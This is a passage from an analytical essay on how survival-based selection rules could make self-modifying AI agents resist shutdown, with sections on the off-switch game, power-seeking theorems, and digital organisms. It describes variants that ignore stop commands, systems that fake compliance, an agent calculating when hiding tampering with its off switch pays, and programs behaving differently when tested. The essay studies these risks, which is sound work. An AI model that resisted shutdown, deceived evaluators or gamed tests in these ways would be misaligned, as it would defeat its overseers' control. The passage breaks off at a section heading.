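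Second, shutdowns must occur during testing, or the loop must predict them. If nobody sends a stop command during the test, S depends only on breakdowns, and the original, B and C all score 0.90. A rule that requires an increase then rejects both B and C. A rule that only forbids a decrease accepts both, so a slow response to stop requests can still get in, but by accident rather than by selection. A loop that estimates survival with a predictive model could select B without testing a stop, if the model predicts that operators will intervene. Automaton doesn't test changes in advance, so any selection happens in live use, where real shutdowns occur.

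Third, the score must count shutdown as death, as it does if it only checks whether the program is still running.

The rule's effect also depends on whether the score tracks a single program or its line of descendants. Hendrycks observes that selection for spreading one's own information does not always produce self-preservation, since an agent may do better by sacrificing itself for similar agents. If the score tracks a line of descendants, and four out of five shutdowns replace the program with its successor, the risk that counts as death is only 0.01, and B's gain shrinks from 0.0225 to 0.0045.

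### Short tests weaken selection

Even when all three conditions hold, the loop still has to detect the difference in survival. In the example, B's true advantage is just over two percentage points. Suppose the loop runs the current program and the variant 100 times each, and keeps the variant if it survives more often. It will keep B about 64% of the time, but it will also keep a variant with no effect on survival 46% of the time, and C, which lowers the score, 27% of the time. With 1,000 runs each, it will keep B 93% of the time, the variant with no effect 49% of the time, and C 5% of the time.

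Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives Self-Evolution*, measured this kind of weak filtering while studying the theft of agent software. They wanted to know whether a hidden mark of ownership would survive if a thief ran the stolen prompts and code through a program that rewrites them to improve performance. They hid one mark in a table listing where an agent should look for household objects in a text-based game. The table raised the agent's success rate from 0.836 to 0.882, so deleting it lowered the success rate by 0.046.

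The rewriting program kept a new version only if it beat its parent on a small batch of games. Li and colleagues calculated that with 3 games per decision, the program would accept a damaging edit that deleted the table 87% as often as an edit with no effect on success. With 10 games, the figure falls to 73%.

In the actual runs with 3 games, any filtering was too weak to detect. Accepted edits destroyed a marked component 29 times, compared with 30.2 expected from the editing models' habits alone. Breaking the agent's tool file lowered success by 0.127, yet the rule accepted 4 of the 9 edits that did so, about the same rate as for edits that left the file working (36 of 87). With 10 games, it accepted none of the 12 edits that broke the file, compared with 29 of the 74 that left it working.

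The longer tests also tended to filter out a harmless change, the deletion of another table in the same file that had no measurable effect on success. The program accepted 2 of the 19 edits that deleted this table, but 27 of the 65 that kept it. Li and colleagues think this difference was mostly due to other damage that came with the deletions. Fault reporting in D benefits instead, because it accompanies an improvement.

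Li and colleagues summarise the danger to a mark in a formula that applies equally well to the code that handles stop commands:

h = r × d × A

The chance that one proposed edit destroys the stop-handling code is h = r × d × A, where r is the chance that the edit touches the part of the program containing that code, d is the chance that such an edit drops the code, and A is the chance that the test then accepts the result. If r is 0.5, d is 0.10 and A is 0.40, each proposal carries a 2% risk. After 50 proposals, the chance that the code is still there is only 36%.

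The value of d depends heavily on the editing model. Llama-3.3-70B preserved 99.9% of the marked table's order per rewrite, while gpt-oss-120b preserved only 0.2%. Qwen3.6 tended to delete data that looked arbitrary or hard-coded, and stop-handling code may look equally pointless in a system that never receives a stop command during testing. However, a command check in the agents' code survived rewriting even by models that deleted data tables, which is some evidence that stop-handling code would survive too. Li and colleagues did not test whether the check would also survive repeated rounds of selection.

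These experiments measured success at a game rather than survival, but the statistical problem is the same. Short tests slow selection for evading shutdown, but they also make it easier for a system to accidentally lose its ability to stop.

### Wild selection or domestication?

Hendrycks makes the much broader claim that competition among companies and armed forces will favour selfish AI agents. Selfish here means spreading one's own information at the expense of others, and it implies no motive. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, has no malice when it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant.

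Hendrycks expects AI systems to have variation, inheritance and unequal rates of spread, which are all that natural selection needs. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. For example, an agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will generally outperform the first and more companies will copy it.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept the first step but think the second depends on who does the selecting. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at unequal rates, as wolves do, but the outcome is very different. *Self-domestication in Homo sapiens* describes a programme, started by Dmitry Belyaev, in which breeders selected silver foxes solely for tameness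 towards humans for more than half a century.

Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI systems domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees, and argues that people select AI for being useful to them. On that view, the danger is that a system will flatter its users, not that it will want to dominate them.

Hendrycks had anticipated this objection and doubts that the distinction helps much, because people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, which may not be what they want. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation became safer in a competitive market because passengers and regulators demanded safety. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what future customers, companies and governments will reward, which is hard to predict.

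There is much less to dispute about a survival rule, because the designer has written down what the loop rewards. Boudry and Friederich's reassurance applies to selection criteria that are unrelated or opposed to those of blind natural selection, such as consumer satisfaction and safety regulations, whereas a survival rule selects for survival itself. They agree that AI systems that had competed for survival over many generations might aggressively resist being switched off.

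Boudry and Friederich also argue that a self-improving AI would choose its own changes by explicit criteria, so its evolution would not be blind. That is true of a system that applies a survival rule to itself, but its explicit criterion is the same one that blind selection would have applied. Its designer is like a fox breeder who chooses to breed whichever foxes live longest. Those foxes would count as domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, which concerns only who controls reproduction, and they stress that something domesticated is not necessarily safe.

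Boudry and Friederich also doubt that selection could produce deceptive systems. They argue that deceiving the selectors seems to require an existing selfish aim, and that the trait would have to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. This objection applies less to a survival rule, because Variant B has no aim and the loop may accept many such edits without anybody looking for them.

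### When operators do the selecting

The domestication argument has some force even under a survival rule, because the program also has to survive its operators. If they shut down programs that misbehave, behaving well is one way to last. Suppose variant E makes fewer of the mistakes that lead operators to stop it, and so halves its shutdown risk. It scores 0.8775, the same as B. Because the rule gives good conduct and evasion the same credit for reducing shutdown risk, the outcome depends on which edit comes up first and what other drawbacks each one has.

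Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model a similar choice. In their model, people restrict the reproduction of AI systems that they judge to be acting for themselves instead of helping humans. A system with that verdict against it loses a fraction π of its offspring. The model has four inherited types and assumes no planning:

- Self-directed systems ignore human wishes and risk the penalty.
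- Compliant systems really do help, at a cost of 10% of their growth.
- Display systems pay 15% to look compliant, and always avoid the penalty.
- Escape systems pay 20% to reproduce outside human control.

In Lo and Zhao's worked example, evaluators misjudge self-directed and compliant systems 10% of the time, and compliant systems grow fastest only if π is between about 0.123 and 0.556. Systems that ignore people grow faster below that range. Systems that fake compliance grow faster above it, because the occasional mistaken penalty slows compliant systems so much.

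The evaluators' accuracy therefore matters more than the severity of the penalty. If evaluators never made mistakes, Lo and Zhao's formulas would give no upper limit on the penalty. With an error rate of 20%, the range of penalties that favours compliance shrinks to between 0.161 and 0.278, and at 30% no penalty favours compliance. Lo and Zhao present these thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and the costs in their example are illustrative.

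The model suggests that, under the survival rule, operators can encourage good behaviour if their shutdowns depend closely on behaviour. But many shutdowns happen for other reasons, such as maintenance, saving money, or the arrival of a better program. Good behaviour gives little protection against these, so variant E's advantage shrinks, while B's slow response protects it whatever the reason for the stop. Cautious operators who often stop a program just to check it would have a similar effect. A system that understood the rule might do more to avoid shutdown than either variant, but the selection argument doesn't depend on such understanding.

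Operators may also find B and E hard to tell apart. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people who breed complex AI systems can judge them only by their outward behaviour, and that tests of that behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures. A monthly count of shutdowns would look the same for both variants. Operators would see the difference only if somebody checked whether each attempted stop had worked.

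Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" settings, where humans control the process, from open "ecosystem" settings. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but want measurable thresholds for deciding when a deployment needs controls. The coding agents in the Gödel-machine family are close to the breeder setting, since researchers run them in closed test environments. Automaton is closer to an ecosystem, because an agent with enough money can start a child agent without anyone's approval.

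Docility bred under human control may not last once that control ends. Lo and Zhao consider a case in which helping people reduces a system's growth by 5% and brings it no special reward. The ratio of fully helpful systems to self-directed ones then falls to about 8% of its starting value over 50 AI generations, which in their model pass within a single human generation.

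## What would an agent that understands the rule do?

Variant B escaped shutdown without representing what a stop command was. A more capable agent could read its own acceptance rule, predict when its operators might stop it, and act on the prediction. Its choices would depend on whether it is only subject to the survival rule or has adopted it. An agent is only subject to the rule if an outside loop keeps or discards its versions by their survival scores while the agent pursues some other goal, such as keeping a tunnel dry. An agent has adopted the rule if it chooses its own actions and modifications by how much they raise its survival score. The first kind of agent may have reason to preserve itself as a means to its other goal, while the second treats self-preservation as an end in itself.

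### Survival in the service of a goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would protect themselves, even if nobody built in a wish to survive. He called such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot cannot play chess once it is off, so it will try to stop people from unplugging it. It will also try to copy itself to other machines and steal resources.

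The robot has the same kind of reason to protect its goal. If it came to prefer draughts, it would play less chess, so a robot that wants to play chess has a reason to prevent the change. Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might have an odd goal that refers to its own stored goal, such as wanting that stored value to be zero. If its goal takes up a lot of storage, it might delete parts it never expects to use. Or it might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and show this to its rivals so that they believe its threats. In each case the agent still uses its present goal to judge whether the change is worth making.

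This kind of self-preservation lasts only as long as it serves the goal. If the robot wants good chess to exist, no matter who plays it, and a stronger robot is ready to take its place, shutdown may serve its goal better. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) makes the related point that losing one copy matters less when many are running. Each copy will usually still want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

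### Which standard does the agent use to judge its future?

Omohundro's argument assumes that an agent foresees what a change to its goal would do, and judges the result by the goal it has now. Everitt and colleagues examined what happens without these assumptions. Their agents can rewrite their own utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is. The agents differ in how they value the future:

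- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as if the modification would not affect them.
- A realistic agent scores the future with its present utility function and correctly predicts how its modified self will act.

Suppose the chess program that can give itself a perfect score forever expects to win six of its next ten games if it leaves its goal alone. After the edit, it would win only one, because its score would no longer depend on its moves.

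| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the edit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues proved general versions of these results. A hedonistic agent can always reach the maximum value by adopting a utility function that rates every outcome as highly as possible. At worst it then strives only to survive, but it might equally stop caring whether anyone shuts it down. An ignorant agent may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will only make modifications that keep its choices optimal by its original utility function. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function.

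Harmless here means harmless to the original goal. If the designers specified that goal badly and want to replace it, a realistic agent will resist. Like the agent Omohundro describes, it protects its current goal, which keeps its own edits from damaging that goal but also makes the agent hard to correct.

### When the means becomes the end

If the realistic agent has the survival score as its utility function, it judges every modification by whether it will still be running afterwards. The theorem implies that it will keep this standard, but it may change anything else about itself, including the job it was built to do. Survival is usually a means to some other goal, as it is for Omohundro's chess robot, but this agent would play chess only if playing helped it survive.

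The reversal makes the agent easier to retrain but harder to shut down. Suppose the operators of the tunnel pumps want to retrain the controller to run traffic lights. If it cares about keeping the tunnel dry, it has a reason to refuse, since the water would rise, but if it cares only about survival, it has a reason to agree, because operators tend to keep useful programs running. If engineers later fill the tunnel with concrete and nobody needs the controller for anything, the survival-driven controller still has as much reason to stay on as before, while one that wanted a dry tunnel no longer has any.

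An agent willing to accept other retraining would still resist an edit that made it care less about continuing to run, since that version would probably be easier to shut down. It would do its job well only as long as that seemed the best way to survive.

An agent is in a different position if something else applies the rule to it. Suppose the controller wants a dry tunnel, but an outside loop selects among its versions by how long they survive. If the loop finds a variant that lasts longer and pumps less, it will keep that variant, even though this works against the current controller's goal. If the controller understood this, its goal of a dry tunnel would give it a reason to score well on survival tests, so that the goal stayed in use. The same goal might also give it a reason to interfere with the loop.

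Enough rounds of selection might eventually make survival the agent's own goal, but they need not. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness, yet people value food and sex for their own sake, and learning about evolution has not changed that. An AI system can similarly learn to pursue something that accompanied its training objective instead of the objective itself, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Salib describes an AI that was rewarded for opening locked chests in a virtual world where keys were always scarcer than chests. When moved to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered every key before opening the last chest.

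A loop that measures survival by money could likewise produce an agent that wants money. Such an agent would usually avoid shutdown, because it earns nothing while it is off. But it might take a profitable risk that an agent devoted to survival would refuse.

### An agent that wants only to keep its code

A pure survival agent appears in the theoretical literature. Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, studied agents that can rewrite their own code. Such an agent is mortal in the sense that it might change itself so that it can no longer pursue its utility. A companion paper by Ring and Orseau, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, lets the environment rewrite the code as well, and defines an agent whose only aim is to prevent this. If c₀ is its original code and cₜ its code at step t, its utility is:

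uₜ = 1 if cₜ = c₀, and 0 otherwise

The agent adds up this utility over a fixed number of future steps and chooses the action with the highest expected total.

The main result is about an agent with a different aim, a reinforcement-learning agent that tries to collect as much reward as it can. Ring and Orseau give it a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets the agent alter its observations, including its reward signal, before they reach it. Once the agent is confident enough that the box exists, it will set its reward to the maximum of 1. It will do this at the latest when its confidence exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, that is two-thirds.

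From then on the agent has nothing to gain from the outside world, but it can still lose the box. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which only a "simpleton" program can replace the agent's code. The simpleton always does the same thing and always receives zero reward. The agent then gets full reward at exactly the steps where its original code is intact, so its utility is the same as the survival agent's. Given full knowledge of the environment, both agents have the same best strategy.

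This is a special case, and Ring and Orseau present their findings as "statements" supported by "arguments" because not all of them have rigorous proofs. But they expect similar behaviour under broader conditions and from agents that have to learn about their environment. If they are right, an agent can end up behaving as if survival were its only goal, even though nobody gave it that goal or selected it for survival. Watching the agent in such an environment would not reveal whether its goal was reward or survival.

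Ring and Orseau prefer a knowledge-seeking agent to the others they compare. It avoids constant use of the delusion box, because observations it has made up teach it little about the world. But it still protects its code so it can keep learning, which means it offers no obvious advantage to operators who want to switch it off.

The survival agent may also keep avoiding an action after it has become safe, which is a problem for a designer who wants robustness. Suppose the environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever it tries a certain action, then restores it. Once the agent considers this pattern likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it never finds out whether the danger has passed. A pump controller with the same caution might stop testing a backup pump because a test once crashed the controller.

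Another thought experiment from Orseau and Ring, the Simpleton Gambit, distinguishes agents that want to survive from agents that survive for the sake of something else. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it, an agent can get its largest possible reward only by making itself unable to choose any further actions. An agent that maximises reward accepts, but the survival agent refuses because its utility drops to zero once its code changes, whatever the reward.

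### Why uncertainty about the goal does not help

One proposal for making agents accept an off switch is to leave them unsure of what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot with a plan whose value to a human is U. The robot does not know U, but the human does. The robot has three options:

- It can carry out the plan at once and bypass the human, which is worth E[U], the expected value of U.
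- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the plan and wait. A rational human lets it proceed if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Without the human's help, the robot can do no better than max(E[U], 0). Waiting is at least as good:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4. Waiting is worth 7, because the human blocks the plan whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore prefers to leave the switch working so that it can find out whether its plan is good.

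This depends on how well the human chooses. If the human makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, and the robot does better to bypass a human who errs more than 30% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot dealing with a human who is not fully rational will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and human error.

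Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that a robot is less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants, and that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They note that their robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

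Now let U be the robot's own survival. Running has some positive value and being off has value 0, so U is never negative. Then max(U, 0) is just U, and the advantage of waiting disappears:

E[max(U, 0)] = E[U] = max(E[U], 0)

The two options tie only if the human also cares only about the robot's survival, and so never presses the switch. Real operators press it for their own reasons. If they do so with probability q, waiting is worth (1 − q)E[U], which is less than E[U] whenever q is above zero. This holds however unsure the robot is about how long it will last, because nothing the human could know would make being off better for the robot than being on.

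An agent like this might still leave the switch alone out of prudence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the operators will shut it down if it complies, and a 20% chance that they will notice and delete it if it tampers with the switch. Complying gives it a 95% chance of survival and tampering 80%, so it complies. If it learns to hide its tampering so well that they notice only 2% of the time, tampering becomes the better choice. Supervision can deter such an agent only while tampering is riskier for it than complying.

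The agent would also favour being stopped when that improves its chances of survival. This would happen if operators switched it off for an hour to repair a fault that would soon have destroyed it, and the score counted the restarted program as the same one. The operators' judgement would then be valuable to the agent again, for the same reason as in the original game.

### Most goals, or this one in particular?

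Omohundro claimed that almost any goal would lead an agent to protect itself. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this claim for idealised agents. Such an agent moves among a finite number of states, always knows which one it is in, and acts optimally. Its goal gives each state a reward, and shutdown is a state it cannot leave. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only where it ends up matters.

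Imagine that the agent can end up in the shutdown state or in any of n other states where it could stay forever. Draw a reward for each state independently from the same continuous distribution. Every state then has the same chance of having the highest reward, so:

P(shutdown is best) = 1/(n + 1)

With one alternative, shutdown is best half the time. With nine alternatives it is best 10% of the time, and with 999 only 0.1%. The agent avoids shutdown because it can reach many more states by staying on, not because it has a special aversion to being off.

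The theorem holds even if the rewards are not random. If we assign any n + 1 different rewards to the states in every possible order, the highest reward falls on shutdown in one of every n + 1 arrangements. Turner and colleagues count rearrangements this way when they write that "most" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. In their example, the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, even if they are unrelated to the game's real scoring.

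The philosophers J. Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad have objected that results about random reward functions are weak evidence about trained systems, because nobody picks a system's goal by shuffling rewards. Turner and colleagues concede some of this. They note that designers try to specify good rewards, which makes some arrangements of rewards much more likely than others, and that trained systems rarely act optimally. They do not claim to have proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

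Later work tries to narrow the gap. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory from optimal to learned behaviour. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews this research, including a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They consider all the goals that fit an agent's training equally well, and argue that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* also notes that Turner himself has argued that trained systems do not optimise reward, and it leaves open whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

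The objection doesn't apply to an agent that has adopted a survival rule, because its goal isn't drawn at random, so we don't need to argue from what most goals have in common. The designer has given shutdown the lowest possible value, so shutdown is never the best outcome, whether the agent has 999 alternatives or only one.

The objection still holds for an agent that is merely subject to the rule, since selection may leave it with some other goal, and we can't determine which from these theorems. The selection argument is the better reason to expect such an agent to avoid shutdown, since it applies whatever the agent wants.

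### Would the agent build its own successor?

Besides operators who might stop it, the agent faces a danger from its own improvement. People worry that an AI more capable than they are might not share their goals, and Salib argues that an AI has the same reason to worry about a more capable successor. He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a stronger AI to collect steel for it. The steel collector starts to dismantle the hardware its creator runs on, and when the creator tries to interfere, the steel collector destroys it.

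Giving the successor the same goal may not help. If each AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two compete for metal. Training both on a single shared reward may not help either, because of goal misgeneralisation. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal into clips, while the second discovers that casting is faster and learns to value that. The second makes more clips, but by the first one's standard it wastes metal. Salib argues that this applies even when an AI retrains itself instead of building a separate system, because it cares whether its present goals carry over.

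The agent could try to check its successor before accepting a change. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) consider agents that approve a self-modification only if they can find a suitable proof about it. This is difficult because there are logical limits on how far a system can reason about itself. If the agent's rules of reasoning are too strong, they become inconsistent and it may approve obviously bad modifications, but if they are too weak, it cannot approve even obviously good ones.

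Salib therefore expects an AI that understands the risk to hold back from improving itself until it can ensure that its successor shares its goals. He thinks recognising the risk is easiest, improving AI is harder, and controlling a successor's goals is hardest, so he predicts that progress will stall for a time at roughly human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If people push ahead regardless, he suggests, AI systems might sabotage the research, partly because people stop running old models once they have better ones.

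The coding agents in the Gödel-machine family edit themselves without such reluctance, but an outside program decides which variants to keep. Salib's argument concerns agents that weigh a modification against their own goals, so these systems are not strong evidence against it.

The argument is especially strong for survival, because that goal refers to whoever has it. If a robot wants as much chess as possible in the world, its copies want the same thing and can work together. But if a program wants to keep itself running, a copy of it wants to keep the copy running, and the two may compete for the same money or storage. An agent that has adopted the rule will treat copies and successors according to what has to survive under the rule.

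| Unit of survival | Would it accept a more capable successor? | What would it resist? |
|---|---|---|
| The running process | Not as a replacement, though it could accept edits made while it runs | Any stop, even for a restart |
| The exact code | No, and it would also refuse lasting edits to itself | Any change to the code |
| The weights | Only if the old weights also remain | Retraining that overwrites them, and deletion |
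| The goal | Yes, if the successor shares the goal | Retraining towards a different goal |
| The line of descendants | Yes, whatever the successor's other goals | An end to the whole line |

Ring and Orseau's survival agent belongs in the second row. It loses utility for as long as any edit to it remains, so it would reject improvements as well as damage. A designer who wants a system that improves itself therefore has to choose a looser definition of what must survive.

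Salib's own argument belongs in the fourth row. He asks whether an AI's goals persist, not whether the later system is strictly the same one, and he accepts that an AI might gladly let a successor replace it if the successor shared its highest priorities. If the unit that must survive is a goal of this kind, operators can switch off old versions without much resistance but will have trouble correcting a goal that turns out to be wrong.

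If the survival that counts is that of a line of descendants, Salib's reason for caution largely disappears. The agent could build a successor with different goals, even one that would dismantle it, as long as the line became more likely to last. Operators could then easily replace any single version. But nothing in the agent's goal would slow the growth of its descendants' abilities, and if the operators tried to end the whole project, the most capable version so far would have strong reason to stop them.

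## What has evolution in computers produced when survival was the test?

Since about 1990, biologists and computer scientists have run populations of small programs, called digital organisms, that copy themselves imperfectly and compete for space in a computer. In some experiments, nobody scores the programs. Those that last long enough to reproduce leave descendants, and the rest disappear. Digital organisms are far simpler than language-model agents and do not plan, so whatever they do to survive results from selection alone.

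### Tierra and its reaper

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, described Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. Ray, a biologist, wrote a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and set it running. The simulated computer makes copying errors, flipping roughly one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so some offspring differ from their parents. Ray used a simulated computer partly for safety, since programs that evolved in the code of real computers might become viruses that would be hard to eradicate.

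The memory soon fills up. Once it is about 80% full, a part of the operating system called the reaper starts removing programs, always taking the one at the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom. A program moves up one place when it causes an error, unless the program ahead of it has made more errors. It moves down one place when it successfully executes either of two difficult instructions, unless the program below it has made fewer errors. Badly flawed programs therefore rise to the top and are removed early. Running correctly delays a program's removal, but its chance of being removed still increases with age.

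Tierra is best known for its parasites. The original program marks the start of its copying routine with one pattern of instructions and its own end with another, and a single-bit change can turn the first pattern into the second. The program then measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lack the copying routine and cannot copy themselves alone. But Tierra lets programs run each other's code, though not overwrite it, so a short program can find and use a neighbour's copying routine. Because it has less to copy, it outcompetes its host when conditions favour small programs.

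Other programs evolved resistance to parasites, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Hyper-parasites then evolved. When a parasite used a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite took over the parasite's processor, and from then on the parasite copied the hyper-parasite's code instead of its own. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction.

These tactics exploited other programs, not the reaper. When hosts were scarce, parasites became more likely to die, because each failed search for a copying routine counted as an error and moved them up the queue. Tierra shows selection for self-preservation only in a weak form, since running without errors postponed removal. Variant E lasted longer in the same way, by giving its operators fewer reasons to stop it. Selection also rewarded reproduction more than long life. When the memory had just filled, programs generally reproduced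 once and then died, and a program that lasted forever without copying itself would have left no descendants.

### Programs that played dead

An experiment in Avida, a later system of the same kind, produced programs that escaped removal by behaving differently when tested. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes the experiment in its collection of researchers' own accounts of unexpected results.

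Programs in Avida that perform certain logical tasks run faster, and so copy themselves faster. Charles Ofria wanted to study how programs come to tolerate mutations without gains in copying speed affecting the results. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate environment. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and kept the rest.

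Copying speeds held steady for a while, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They seemed not to reproduce in the test, but in the population, where the inputs varied, they copied themselves faster than their parents.

Ofria changed the test to use the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but speeds kept rising because some programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that increased their speed. A program that performs them half the time has a 50% chance of looking slow in one test but only a 0.1% chance of looking slow in ten tests in a row, so repeating the test would catch most of these programs. But one that performs them 5% of the time would still pass all ten tests 60% of the time, though it would also gain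 less speed. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speed along each line of descent during normal running and deleting any program that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors.

This is the closest precedent for a variant that passes an acceptance test without having the property being tested for. Ofria wanted to exclude programs that copied quickly, but the test excluded only those that did so during the test. Fast copying was an advantage everywhere else, and at first nobody rechecked programs that had passed.

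The same could happen if a designer added a stop test to a survival rule, so that each variant had to halt on command in a closed test environment. If the command always came in the tenth minute, a variant that obeyed stop commands only in that minute would pass the test and then outlast the variants that always obeyed. It would not need to represent that it was being tested. The pressure to behave differently under test appears when the designer adds a test for a trait that shortens survival. A survival rule on its own doesn't create this pressure, because its test and the outside world reward the same thing.

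Programs that played dead gamed Ofria's test, but selection also favored the behavior as self-preservation, because it kept the experimenter from deleting them. This is a single anecdote, and Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection shows that such things happen but not how often.

### Games in which only death counts

Samuel Schmidgall and Joseph Hays came closer to a pure survival rule in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*. They used Atari games and standard robot-control tasks but ignored the scores and specified only when a player dies. Each player is controlled by a small neural network and occupies one cell in a row. At every step, each living player has some chance of placing a mutated copy of itself in a neighbouring cell if that cell is empty. A player's death frees its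 cell. Players that live longer therefore tend to leave more copies, without any program comparing them.

In the simplest task, a player balances a pole on a moving cart and dies if the pole tips too far. The first 200 players lasted about 100 steps on average. Soon after the 300th, a player appeared that never dropped the pole. Its copies filled all 32 cells, and no more players died. The run took about a minute on an ordinary processor.

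In Pong, a player died when the ball got past its paddle, but winning also ended the game. The opponent always reacts the same way, and the population evolved to hold the paddle at a spot where the ball would keep coming back forever. In Space Invaders, where destroying the last alien ends the game, players shot all but one of the aliens and then kept dodging its fire.

In the version of Boxing where one punch was fatal, players stood in a corner and punched rapidly. The opponent walked into the punches, backed away and came forward again, but never threw one. In the more forgiving version, a player died when its opponent took the lead. Players that won quickly did well at first, but a match ends as soon as either boxer reaches 100 points. Later players scored only when they had to and let the two-minute clock run out.

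In Pong, Space Invaders and the forgiving version of Boxing, players survived by leaving the job unfinished, because finishing it would have ended the game. A survival rule could have the same effect on any program that its operators switch off once the work is done. For example, if a program corrects errors in a database and stops after the last one, a variant that always leaves one error in place will outlast it. The variant postpones its own shutdown even though nobody has sent it a stop command.

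Schmidgall and Hays got players to pursue a game's goal by making their survival depend on it. In BattleZone, a tank game, players that only had to stay alive avoided the enemy and drove aimlessly, because the game gets harder as they destroy more tanks. When players also had to destroy tanks to replenish a store of energy, they destroyed a median of 102 over five lives. In Pong, players that had to score regularly found a position from which they sometimes scored and never conceded a point.

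A requirement to gain energy in order to survive still rewards any behavior that produces the energy. A robot arm that had to touch a series of targets spun in circles until it hit them all. It moved precisely only after the experimenters made movement use up energy too. Automaton's wallet is similar to such an energy store.

Survival was also a noisy test, because each player has only one life and a good variant can die through bad luck. In a walking task with some randomness in the players' movements, lifespans repeatedly rose and then collapsed, and some populations died out. The populations became more stable once only 10% of offspring carried mutations and copies could settle in any cell.

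Two other game-playing programs show how much depends on the definition of death. Lehman and colleagues describe a player of the Atari game Q\*bert that evolved to jump off the platform so that an enemy would follow it down. It earned points for the enemy's death, and because of a bug the game did not count its own fall as a lost life, so it could repeat this until time ran out. The programmer Tom Murphy reported in 2013 that his game-playing program stacked the blocks badly in Tetris and then paused the game just before it would have lost. Murphy's program searched for good moves instead of evolving, but pausing would pass many survival tests because a paused game is never lost.

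These players gamed the measure of survival. They also preserved themselves in the sense of delaying their own end, but no operator tried to stop them, so the experiments cannot show how selection would respond if one did.

Selection for survival alone can produce useful behaviour instead of a loophole. *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes an experiment led by Aaron Walsman at the Kempner Institute, in which thousands of simple agents had to find food and water on a large grid. The agents had no goal or reward and changed only through mutation. Where food and water lay far apart, agents with good senses, such as an internal compass, reliably evolved to make long journeys between them. Better senses also affected whether agents evolved to fight over squares, where the winner took everything. In small worlds, useful behaviour often appeared and then vanished,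 while larger populations could recover from early accidents.

Foraging is an ordinary survival skill, and fighting is self-preservation at a rival's expense, but neither involves an operator. The effect of the senses suggests that what a program can sense limits what selection can produce. A program that receives no warning of a shutdown cannot evolve a response to the warning, though it might still become harder to stop, as variant B did.

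### Slow programs that mutations rarely break

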